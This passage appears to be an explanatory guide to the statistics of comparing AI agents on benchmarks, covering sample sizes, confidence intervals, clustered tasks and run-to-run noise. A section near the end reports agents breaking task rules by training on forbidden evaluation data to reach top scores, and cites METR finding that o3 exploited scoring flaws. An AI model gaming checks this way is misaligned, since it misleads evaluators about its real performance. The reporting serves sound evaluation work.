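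Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the number of tasks needed. It multiplies a sample size based on one agent's variance by 1 − ρ, which leaves out the other agent's variance. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

These numbers apply to a single comparison with the number of tasks fixed in advance. Comparing many pairs of agents, or stopping as soon as the lead looks large enough, requires stricter thresholds and usually more tasks.

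### The smallest gap a given benchmark can detect

Often the number of tasks is fixed and the evaluator wants to know what it can tell her. Solving the same equation for δ gives the *smallest detectable gap*. For shared tasks, where σ² = d − δ², it is

δ = √(7.85 × d / (n + 7.85))

| Tasks | Independent samples near 75% | Shared tasks, 20% discordant | Shared tasks, 12% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
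| 50 | 24 points | 16 points | none |
| 100 | 17 points | 12 points | 9.3 points |
| 500 | 7.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |

For 50 tasks at 12% discordance, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 12.8 points, but the gap can't exceed 12 points because the agents disagree on only 12% of tasks. Even if the better agent won every discordant task, the exact test would detect the 12-point gap only 56% of the time. A gap of a given size is easier to detect between agents that rarely disagree, but the gap between such agents can't be very large.

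The same limit applies to *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 test items. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap among them is 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two, 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, the approximation gives a smallest detectable gap of 34 points at 25% discordance, which is impossible because the gap can't exceed the discordance rate. *PolyRoute* sensibly does not rank systems within a language.

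A gap below the smallest detectable gap may still turn out to be significant, but *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the test misses such gaps more than 20% of the time. In one of its comparisons, two ways of choosing video frames gave different results on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favouring one and 17 the other. The smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points, so the near-tie is compatible with a true difference of several points.

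It can help to plan around the number of discordant tasks, those where only one of the two agents succeeds, rather than the total number of tasks. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, calculates that the exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs for 80% power if the true split is three to one. If 12% of tasks are discordant, reaching 30 takes about 250 tasks in total, and a three-to-one split is a 6-point gap in success rate.

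### Repeated runs and clustered tasks

Some discordant tasks are just luck. If A attempted all the tasks twice, the two sets of results would usually differ on some tasks, and the expected discordance rate would be twice A's run noise. Pairing removes variation in difficulty that the agents share, but it can't remove this kind of luck, because A's luck on a task is unrelated to B's. More runs per task do reduce it. Miller separates the two sources of variance:

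n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' pass probabilities, σ_A² and σ_B² are their run noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² equal to 1/9 and each model's run noise equal to 1/6. Increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, while ten times as many questions with one run on each would lower it to 4.2.

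With several runs per task, each agent has a pass rate on each task instead of a single pass or failure, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The evaluator can subtract one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and compute the standard error from these differences.

To allow for clusters, Miller computes the clustered standard error from these differences instead of from one agent's scores. The error bar widens when a repository suits one agent better than the other, but a repository that is equally hard for both has little effect because its difficulty cancels in the subtraction.

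The evaluator can multiply the required number of tasks by the design effect, calculated using the intraclass correlation of the differences. With five bugs per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the 370 tasks for a 5-point gap become about 520. The design effect can be much larger when clusters are large. Kotawala grouped 12,032 exam questions by their 14 subjects and found one pair of neighbouring models, 6.6 points apart, whose differences had an intraclass correlation of only 0.036. But each subject had about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5, and the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621. An estimate from 14 clusters is rough, but even a gap of 6.6 points on thousands of questions may depend on a few subjects.

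### When the difference is not significant

The interval for A's lead includes both a 16-point lead for A and an 8-point lead for B, so the non-significant result doesn't show that the two are equally good. To claim that they are about equally good, the evaluator first has to set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference she would ignore.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies the standard method, a pair of one-sided tests, to models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. One tests whether the data rule out that A is better by the margin or more, and the other tests the same for B. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the agents are equivalent within the margin. An easy check is whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. For A and B that interval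 runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence within 5 points.

Equivalence takes a lot of data. Singh calculates that a 2-point margin needs 1,855 tasks at 12% discordance, for 80% power when the true difference is zero. That number is too low. Each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success with 1,855 tasks, but both have to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula:

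n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / margin²

This gives about 2,570 tasks for a 2-point margin and about 410 for a 5-point margin. The evaluator needs more tasks if the true difference is not zero. For example, a true difference of 1 point leaves only 1 point between it and the nearer end of a 2-point margin, so the evaluator needs about 7,400 tasks.

Singh's number is right for a buyer who only needs to know that a cheaper agent is not worse by more than the margin. That requires only one of the two tests, and 1,855 tasks give that test 80% power for a 2-point margin.

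Equivalence claims about compressed models seem rarely to rest on a margin declared in advance. None of the 16 that Singh audited did. Two models with equal average scores can also behave differently. Among 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version, 145 had identical scores, but in 128 of those the two versions answered different items correctly.

With enough tasks, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the interval for A's lead ran from 0.5 to 1.5 points, A would be better, but its lead would be too small to matter to a buyer with a 2-point margin.

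### Power computed from the observed gap

After a non-significant result, power calculated from the observed gap can't show whether the test had a good chance of detecting a real difference. For a given test, this "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. If the measured gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, p is 0.05 and the observed power is about 50%. A smaller gap gives a higher p and a lower observed power, so a non-significant result always has observed power below about 50%, however many tasks there were.

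The same problem affects sample sizes computed from the observed gap. Kotawala divides the actual number of tasks by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power, and proposes this ratio as a guide to benchmark design. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio carries no more information than the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has a ratio of about one half, so reporting the ratio as well adds no evidence about which model is better.

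The gap assumed in a power calculation should come from outside the data, such as the smallest difference that would change the buyer's choice. Gelman and Carlin (2014) caution in *Beyond Power Calculations* that the true difference may well be smaller than this threshold. An evaluation with 80% power to detect a 5-point gap has much less power if the agents are 2 points apart. Using the gap from an earlier small study is also risky, because studies that look interesting tend to have overestimated it.

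### How low power distorts significant gaps

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If ten of 50 tasks are discordant, a result is significant only when one agent wins at least nine of the ten, which is a gap of at least 16 points. If A's true lead is 4 points, every significant result therefore overstates the size of that lead at least fourfold. A wins nine or more in about 4.6% of evaluations and B in about 0.2%, so about one significant result in 29 favours the wrong agent.

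Gelman and Carlin define the *Type S error rate* as the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign, and the *exaggeration ratio* as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The table gives both for a true lead of 4 points at 20% discordance, using the normal approximation.

| Shared tasks | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
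|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 11 points | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 25% | 8 points | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 52% | 5.5 points | 1.4 | below 0.01% |
| 970 | 80% | 4.5 points | 1.1 | practically none |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem only when it falls below about 10%.

One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (standard error 3.3 points, p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is unlikely to exceed 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the size of the difference about eightfold on average. The same would be true of a comparison between two agents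 whose true success rates differ by 1 point, if they were tested on about 110 shared tasks and exactly one of them succeeded on 12% of those tasks.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticizes *Beyond Power Calculations*, arguing that these two quantities don't help researchers design studies or interpret results properly. (Type M errors are errors of magnitude, which the exaggeration ratio measures.) It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. For example, the evaluator would test whether the data rule out a lead for A of 2 points or less. This is a better test for a buyer who doesn't care about tiny differences, and it limits how often she will mistake one for an important lead.

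Whatever significance threshold an evaluator uses, the measured gaps that clear it will on average be larger than the true gaps, and this bias is worst when power is low. The evaluator can avoid this selection by reporting every gap with its interval, significant or not.

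## Simulations of error bars on small samples

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true pass rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Researchers can't check this on a real agent, whose true pass rate is unknown, but they can check it in a simulation, where they choose the rate. For example, they might set the pass rate to 70%, have a computer draw thousands of samples of 50 pass-or-fail results, and compute an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain 70% is called the *coverage*. If it is well below 95%, the error bars understate the uncertainty.

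The usual interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is called a *normal interval*. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. In simple cases, the binomial distribution gives the interval's exact coverage without simulation. If the true pass rate is 70% and there are 50 tasks, the interval contains 70% whenever the agent passes between 29 and 40 tasks, which happens 93.5% of the time. If the true pass rate is 95% and there are 20 tasks, coverage is only 64%.

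### Coverage at 3 to 300 tasks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of language models. For a single score, they drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, or 80,000 sets in all. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds changed the coverage by only about 0.1 points.

With 100 tasks, the 95% normal interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87% with 30 tasks, 77% with ten and 50% with three. The table shows all four settings.

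| Setting | Sample sizes | Normal interval | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, independent tasks | 3 to 100 tasks | 92.5% coverage at 100 tasks, less below | Wilson and Bayesian intervals |
| One agent, clustered tasks | 10, 30, 100 and 300 tasks in 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters | Too narrow on small samples, even with clustered standard errors | A Bayesian model of the clusters |
| Two agents, separate samples | 3 to 100 tasks each | Far below the stated coverage on small samples | Bayesian intervals |
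| Two agents, shared tasks | 3 to 100 tasks | Below the stated coverage on small samples | Bayesian intervals, best when they model the pairing |

The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in these tests because the simulation drew its pass rates from the same distribution as their prior, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This match guarantees an average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried pass rates concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%. On small samples, the mismatch with the prior tended to make the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow, but the problem faded quickly as tasks were added.

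### Twenty passes out of twenty

Suppose an agent passes all 20 of its tasks. Its observed variance is 1 × 0 = 0, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 passes don't prove that the agent never fails. Three other intervals avoid this problem.

The *Wilson interval* contains every pass rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from p instead of the score. For 20 passes out of 20, this requires 1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20), so p must be at least 20/(20 + 1.96²), or 83.9%.

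The 95% *Clopper-Pearson interval* excludes any pass rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. For example, an agent with pass rate p passes all 20 tasks with probability p²⁰, which equals 2.5% at p = 83.2%, so the interval for an agent that passes all 20 is 83.2% to 100%. The interval contains the true pass rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary.

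The *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the pass rate before the test. With a uniform prior, s passes and f failures give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. If the evaluator accepts the prior, she can say that the true rate lies inside the interval with 95% probability.

| 95% interval | 20 of 20 tasks | 35 of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
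| Normal | 100% to 100% | 57.3% to 82.7% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 56.2% to 80.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 55.4% to 82.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 56.2% to 80.9% |

The Bayesian interval leaves out 100%, even though the agent never failed, because it cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution. Taking the most probable 95% instead gives an interval of 86.7% to 100%.

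Normal intervals also go wrong when a score is just short of perfect. With one, two or three failures in 20 tasks, the upper end is above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found some normal intervals with zero width and others that extended beyond the possible range in results from a 20-question LangChain benchmark, in which agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one per letter.

### Differences between two agents

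In the paired simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the two agents' pass rates independently, so the average gap was 33 percentage points, much larger than the gap between A and B. When they made the pass rates equal, the normal and Bayesian paired intervals had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the gap grew. The case against the normal interval is therefore weaker for agents of nearly equal quality.

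The normal interval can still fail badly for such agents. If two agents agree on all 50 tasks, the interval for their difference has zero width. An adjustment by Bonett and Price adds two imaginary tasks, one that only the first agent passes and one that only the second passes, and then applies the normal formula. The interval for the two agents that agree on every task then extends 5.3 points either side of zero. For A and B, the interval for A's lead was −8 to +16 points and becomes −9 to +17.

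*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared these methods on samples of 15 to 100 tasks, including pairs of agents with very lopsided disagreements. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and better control of false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 tasks. A likely reason is that it draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the results, and fewer candidates fit as the results become more precise.

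### The bootstrap on few tasks

The bootstrap draws tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Researchers like it because it needs no formula for the standard error.

But resampling can't produce an outcome that the original sample lacks. If the agent passed all 20 tasks, it passes all 20 in every resample, and the interval again has zero width. Even when the agent fails some tasks, the spread of the resampled scores equals the simple standard error, so the bootstrap has much the same weakness as the normal interval. More resamples don't help. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples and still found coverage too low.

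In almost every setting Arawjo tested, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than stated. For paired pass-or-fail results, no version reached the stated coverage even with 100 tasks, and he advises against using bootstrap intervals on fewer than that. The smooth bootstrap did reach it for partial-credit scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested a simple remedy, adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before resampling. In simulations with 10 to 250 outcomes, this brought coverage to 95% or more for every pass rate tried between 50% and 95%. For 20 passes out of 20, the method gives an interval from about 86% to 100%.

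### Clustered standard errors on few clusters

If 100 bugs come from five repositories, the evaluator has only five independent groups for estimating how much repositories differ, so the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. It also tends to be too low, because the clustered formula measures deviations from the sample's own average, which is closer to the sampled repositories than the true average is.

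The usual first remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 clusters, 2.26 for ten, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two. In the earlier example, where A passed either everything or nothing in each of ten repositories, the t multiplier widens the interval from ±28 points to ±33.

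Anglin tested this correction on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, which correspond to tasks from 5 to 50 repositories. The true accuracy was 90%, and the correlation between results on texts by the same person was about 0.1. Her method divides the sample size by the design effect, multiplies the result by (1.96/t)², and uses this adjusted sample size in a Wilson interval or the similar Agresti-Coull interval. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Agresti-Coull coverage was 93.0% with the design effect alone and 94.7% with both corrections.

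The earlier sample of 100 tasks from 20 repositories is statistically equivalent to about 45 independent tasks, or 40 after the t correction. For a score of 70%, the Wilson interval based on 40 tasks runs from about 55% to 82%. The normal formula gives 61% to 79% if all 100 tasks are treated as independent.

In Anglin's simulations with 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, never reached 95% coverage, and its coverage stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure, and resampling people and then texts within each person, gave 94.7% coverage with 20 people. The same method was too conservative with only about three texts per person. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites two older remedies from survey statistics and economics, a bias correction by Bell and McCaffrey (2002) and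 a bootstrap for clustered errors by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008).

The clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues were a harsh test of clustered standard errors. Their settings imply an average within-cluster correlation of about 0.6, and only about one in ten simulated evaluations had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Clustered standard errors should perform better on real repositories if those differ less from one another than the simulated clusters did.

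### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* gives each repository its own pass rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the individual rates together with the average and spread of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where θ is the agent's overall pass rate and a larger d means that repositories differ less.

Suppose θ is 70% and the correlation within repositories is 0.3, which gives d = 2.33. If A passes all five bugs in one repository, the model estimates its pass rate there as (5 + 2.33 × 0.7)/(5 + 2.33), or 90%. If A fails all five in another, the estimate is 22%. The model in effect adds 2.33 tasks of average difficulty to each repository, so the estimates for repositories with few tasks move furthest towards the average.

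This assumes that the evaluator has no reason beforehand to expect one repository to be easier than another, or has built that reason into the model. It also assumes that the common distribution has roughly the right shape. The evaluator also needs a prior for d, which matters a great deal with two repositories and very little with 60. Bowyer and colleagues used the same distribution of d to generate their data and as the prior, so their simulations show how well the model works when that prior is right. Their extra tests with fixed overall pass rates also drew d from the prior.

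The same approach can handle other kinds of dependence. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each participant and each expert judged every system several times. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers on many data sets at once. Its model has a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each data set separately, and it gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent.

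In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are hierarchical but don't have to be Bayesian. A typical one sets the log-odds of a pass to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. It gives error bars and also estimates how hard each task is and how much of the variance comes from each source. According to Arawjo, Keller and colleagues acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any method without priors.

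### When the normal interval is good enough

Normal intervals work well when samples are large and their assumptions hold, and Bowyer and colleagues consider them appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. In their paper's title, they advise against using them with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but they don't set an exact boundary because it depends on the context. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples. Arawjo's advice is for samples of fewer than 100 tasks, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

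The normal interval's coverage depends on the pass rate as much as on the number of tasks, because the sample must contain a reasonable number of both passes and failures. With 100 tasks, coverage is 95% if the true pass rate is 70%, but 87% if the true pass rate is 98%. Even 500 tasks can be too few, since an agent that fails one task in 500 on average would pass all of them 37% of the time and get an interval of zero width.

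For A's 35 passes out of 50, switching to the Wilson interval moves each end by less than two points. For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, it moves each end by about 0.2 points. Both corrections are small compared with the error from counting repeated runs as separate tasks. The Wilson interval is still the better default for a single pass rate, because it takes no extra effort and protects against errors in extreme cases.

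### Simulated tasks and real ones

In a simulation, the programmer draws the tasks at random. Arawjo also drew small samples from recorded benchmark results, using the average over the full benchmark as the true value. This made his tests more realistic because the score distributions were real rather than invented. But the samples were still random, so the tests measure how well 50 tasks predict the rest of the same benchmark, but not how well they predict future bugs.

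Suppose agent A would fix 70% of all bugs but 85% of those in one repository, and all 50 of the evaluator's tasks come from that repository. In a simulation, the Wilson interval would contain 85% about 95% of the time. It would contain 70%, the rate the evaluator wants to estimate, only about a third of the time.

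## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Researchers measure how much run noise real agents have by running the same agent on the same tasks many times without changing the settings. A simulation can't provide this measurement, because it only tests whether an error bar is right for an amount of run noise that the researcher chooses.

### Ten runs on 500 software issues

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperatures, the usual one and zero.

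Depending on the setting, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These figures are consistent, because the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is better to report because the range tends to grow as runs are added.

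If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 3 points about one time in six. A researcher who changes an agent, runs it once and sees a 2-point improvement therefore has little evidence that the change helped. On 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be √10 times as large, or 4.7 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

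Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation, which rose in four of the six combinations of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. DeepSWE-preview's score also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other.

Even at temperature zero, rounding and the way a server groups requests can change a single token (a short piece of text), and every later token depends on the earlier ones. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

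### Nine runs for 2 points, 36 for 1 point

Bjarnason and colleagues use these measurements to plan comparisons. Suppose an evaluator runs the whole benchmark n times with each of two agents, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. To detect a difference of Δ points with 80% power at the 5% level, she can use the earlier sample-size formula, with runs in place of tasks and 2σ² as the variance of the difference:

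n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent (15.7 × 2.25/4 ≈ 8.8), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The 1-point difference would take only eight runs at the lowest observed standard deviation and 51 at the highest.

The formula treats σ as known, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. If ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for σ is about 1.0 to 2.7 points, so the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference ranges from five to 30. Wang points out that computing the variance between runs on each task and averaging over the tasks gives a less noisy estimate than comparing the totals.

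All the runs use the same 500 tasks, so σ measures run noise but not task noise. Nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference on these tasks with 80% power, but a claim about new tasks must also account for task noise. Suppose the gap between the two agents' pass probabilities has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. Task noise then has a standard error of 20/√500 = 0.9 points, and the power of the nine-run comparison falls to about 42%. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power would be 2.5 points.

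Wang gives an extreme example in which two models have each memorised about half the questions on a 100-question test, at random, and know nothing else. If one happens to have memorised five more questions than the other, it will score higher however many times a researcher repeats the test, although neither model is better on new questions.

### Run noise in scores and in differences

Wang's measurements seem to contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that repeated runs do little to narrow a model's error bar. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, task noise in the difference between two models was usually less than half as large as run noise, measured as standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, he compared two series of checkpoints saved during training from the same starting model. Task noise was about a sixth of run noise, so averaging 36 runs would cut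 the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' calculation was for single scores, while Wang studied paired differences, where much of the task noise cancels. The test Zhou and colleagues used also had unusually little run noise to remove. They set a low temperature, and on average a model had the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Even so, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard remained unresolved after five runs per problem.

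Wang also notes that for agents with similar scores, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the simple standard error of one score. For A and B this gives 6.5 points, close to the 6.3 computed from their discordant tasks. For two agents that pass about 35% of SWE-bench Verified, it gives 2.1 points. If each agent has run noise of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs has run noise of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. So for agents whose scores vary as much as some that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, run noise could account for nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison of single runs. Repeated runs are then well worth doing, especially when the two agents are versions of the same system.

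### Intraclass correlation as a measure of consistency

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting an intraclass correlation with every score. For repeated runs, this is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA. They also ran eight systems 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

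They treat a higher correlation as a sign of a more consistent agent and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too, but their own data count against this. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30 and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63, which they interpret as better consistency. Yet the variances they report imply that GPT-5 had about twice as much run noise, 0.094 compared with 0.044. Nearly every question was too hard for GPT-4o, so its results varied little between runs and its correlation was also low. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lowest correlation of the eight systems but also the narrowest confidence interval. Reporting the variance between questions and the variance between runs separately avoids this confusion.

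Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that a stable estimate of the correlation takes 8 to 16 runs per task, or at least 32 on hard tasks, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. Most of that fall seems to come from their formula, which counts the noise left after averaging the runs as differences between tasks. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, this error alone would produce estimates of about 0.40 with four runs and 0.35 with eight. Their actual estimates were 0.38 and 0.34, and fell to 0.30 with 64 runs. Zhou and colleagues, who correct for this error, estimated the correlation to within about 0.1 on average from two or three runs on each of half their problems.

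### Fifty-two runs on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran a single task 584 times in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. The agent receives a working program that trains a model to predict which US flights will leave late, and it has 40 experiments to improve the program. The researchers score the finished program by its AUC on a million flights the agent never saw. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting program scores 0.7148.

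The main study paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models and ran every pairing 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Both figures exclude runs that broke the task's rules. Scoring on a million flights has a sampling error of about 0.0005, which explains almost none of the variation within a pairing.

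Many evaluators run each agent three times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared scaffolds on the same model using every possible set of three runs from their data. Depending on the pair, the scaffold with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from picking a winner at random.

To calculate how many runs a reliable comparison would take, they use the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues, with 15.7 rounded up to 16. In a further 156 runs, they added GLM-5.3, a larger relative of GLM-5.3 Flash.

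| Comparison | Gap in average AUC | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, over three scaffolds | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst scaffold on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers are probably too low for planning a new study. The scaffold gaps are the widest observed for each model, so they likely overstate the true differences. The middle scaffold is even harder to distinguish from its neighbours.

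The design can detect a real difference. The larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors, but someone who ran each model only once would see the smaller one ahead 28% of the time.

The ranking of the three scaffolds also changed with the model. Pi had the lowest average on GLM-5.3 Flash and the highest on the other two models. Compared with GLM-5.3 Flash, Pi's score relative to OpenCode improved by more than three standard errors on each of the other models, which is hard to attribute to run noise. But the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the data, and both comparisons use the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs, so the pattern needs to be tested on new runs.

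### Picking a good result and ranking agents

A buyer who only wants one good program needs far fewer runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered a policy of making several attempts, rejecting any that break the rules, and keeping the one that scores best on a set of 100,000 labelled flights available to the agent. The median AUC of the chosen program is 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one, and 0.0136 higher with ten. Most of the benefit is protection against a bad attempt, since going from one attempt to ten raises the 5th percentile of AUC by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2.

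The buyer can choose a program from so few attempts because she can measure each finished program almost exactly. Within a pairing, scores on the 100,000 flights put the programs in nearly the same order as scores on the hidden million. To rank two pairings, she has to estimate how good their future attempts will be on average, and each finished program is only one sample of what its pairing can produce. Variation between runs makes that estimate less precise, but it helps her when she is choosing a program because it gives her a wider range to choose from.

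In one setting that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of software issues on a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. A user gets the higher rate only if she can tell which of the five patches is correct, and outside a benchmark she usually has no hidden tests to check them with.

An agent that is worse on average can also be better when the user keeps the best of several attempts. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly. Another always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the rest, so its average is higher, at 50%. But given enough attempts and a reliable checker to identify correct answers, the first model solves every question, while the second still solves only half.

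### Rule-breaking at the top of the scores

The flight task's rules allow an agent to use the labelled evaluation flights to check its model but not to train it. They also forbid computing features from the batch of flights the model is scoring. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced both kinds of violation through the code from every run in the main study and read every flagged case. Ten of the 312 runs broke a rule, five the first and five the second. The seven highest scores in the study came from these runs. Without the ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

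None of these runs saw the hidden test flights. Training on the evaluation file gave a model extra data from the same year as those flights, so its predictions for them may really have improved, but the task did not allow training on that file.

The violations made little difference to the comparison of averages, since including them changes the spread between the six pairings only from 0.0095 to 0.0098. They matter much more to someone who keeps only the highest-scoring run. Seven of the 312 runs, about 2%, had violations. At that rate, ten attempts have about a 20% chance of including at least one such run, which would have the highest score. A buyer therefore has to check for violations before comparing scores. The researchers suggest preventing violations where possible, for example by letting the agent request a score on the evaluation flights without giving it the labels. Their traces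 detect only the kinds of violation that the traces were designed to detect.

They cite a similar case from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, and that counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts.

Some of the lowest-scoring runs finish without making a genuine attempt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates these failures from variation among genuine attempts. It also reports the variance with and without them, because selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate.

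### Infrastructure settings

Repeated runs average out only the factors that vary between runs. If one agent has more memory than another in every run, adding runs narrows the error bar, but the measured difference between the agents still includes the effect of the extra memory.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much limits on memory and processing power change an agent's score. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, recommends an amount of each resource for every task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendation to no limit at all. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

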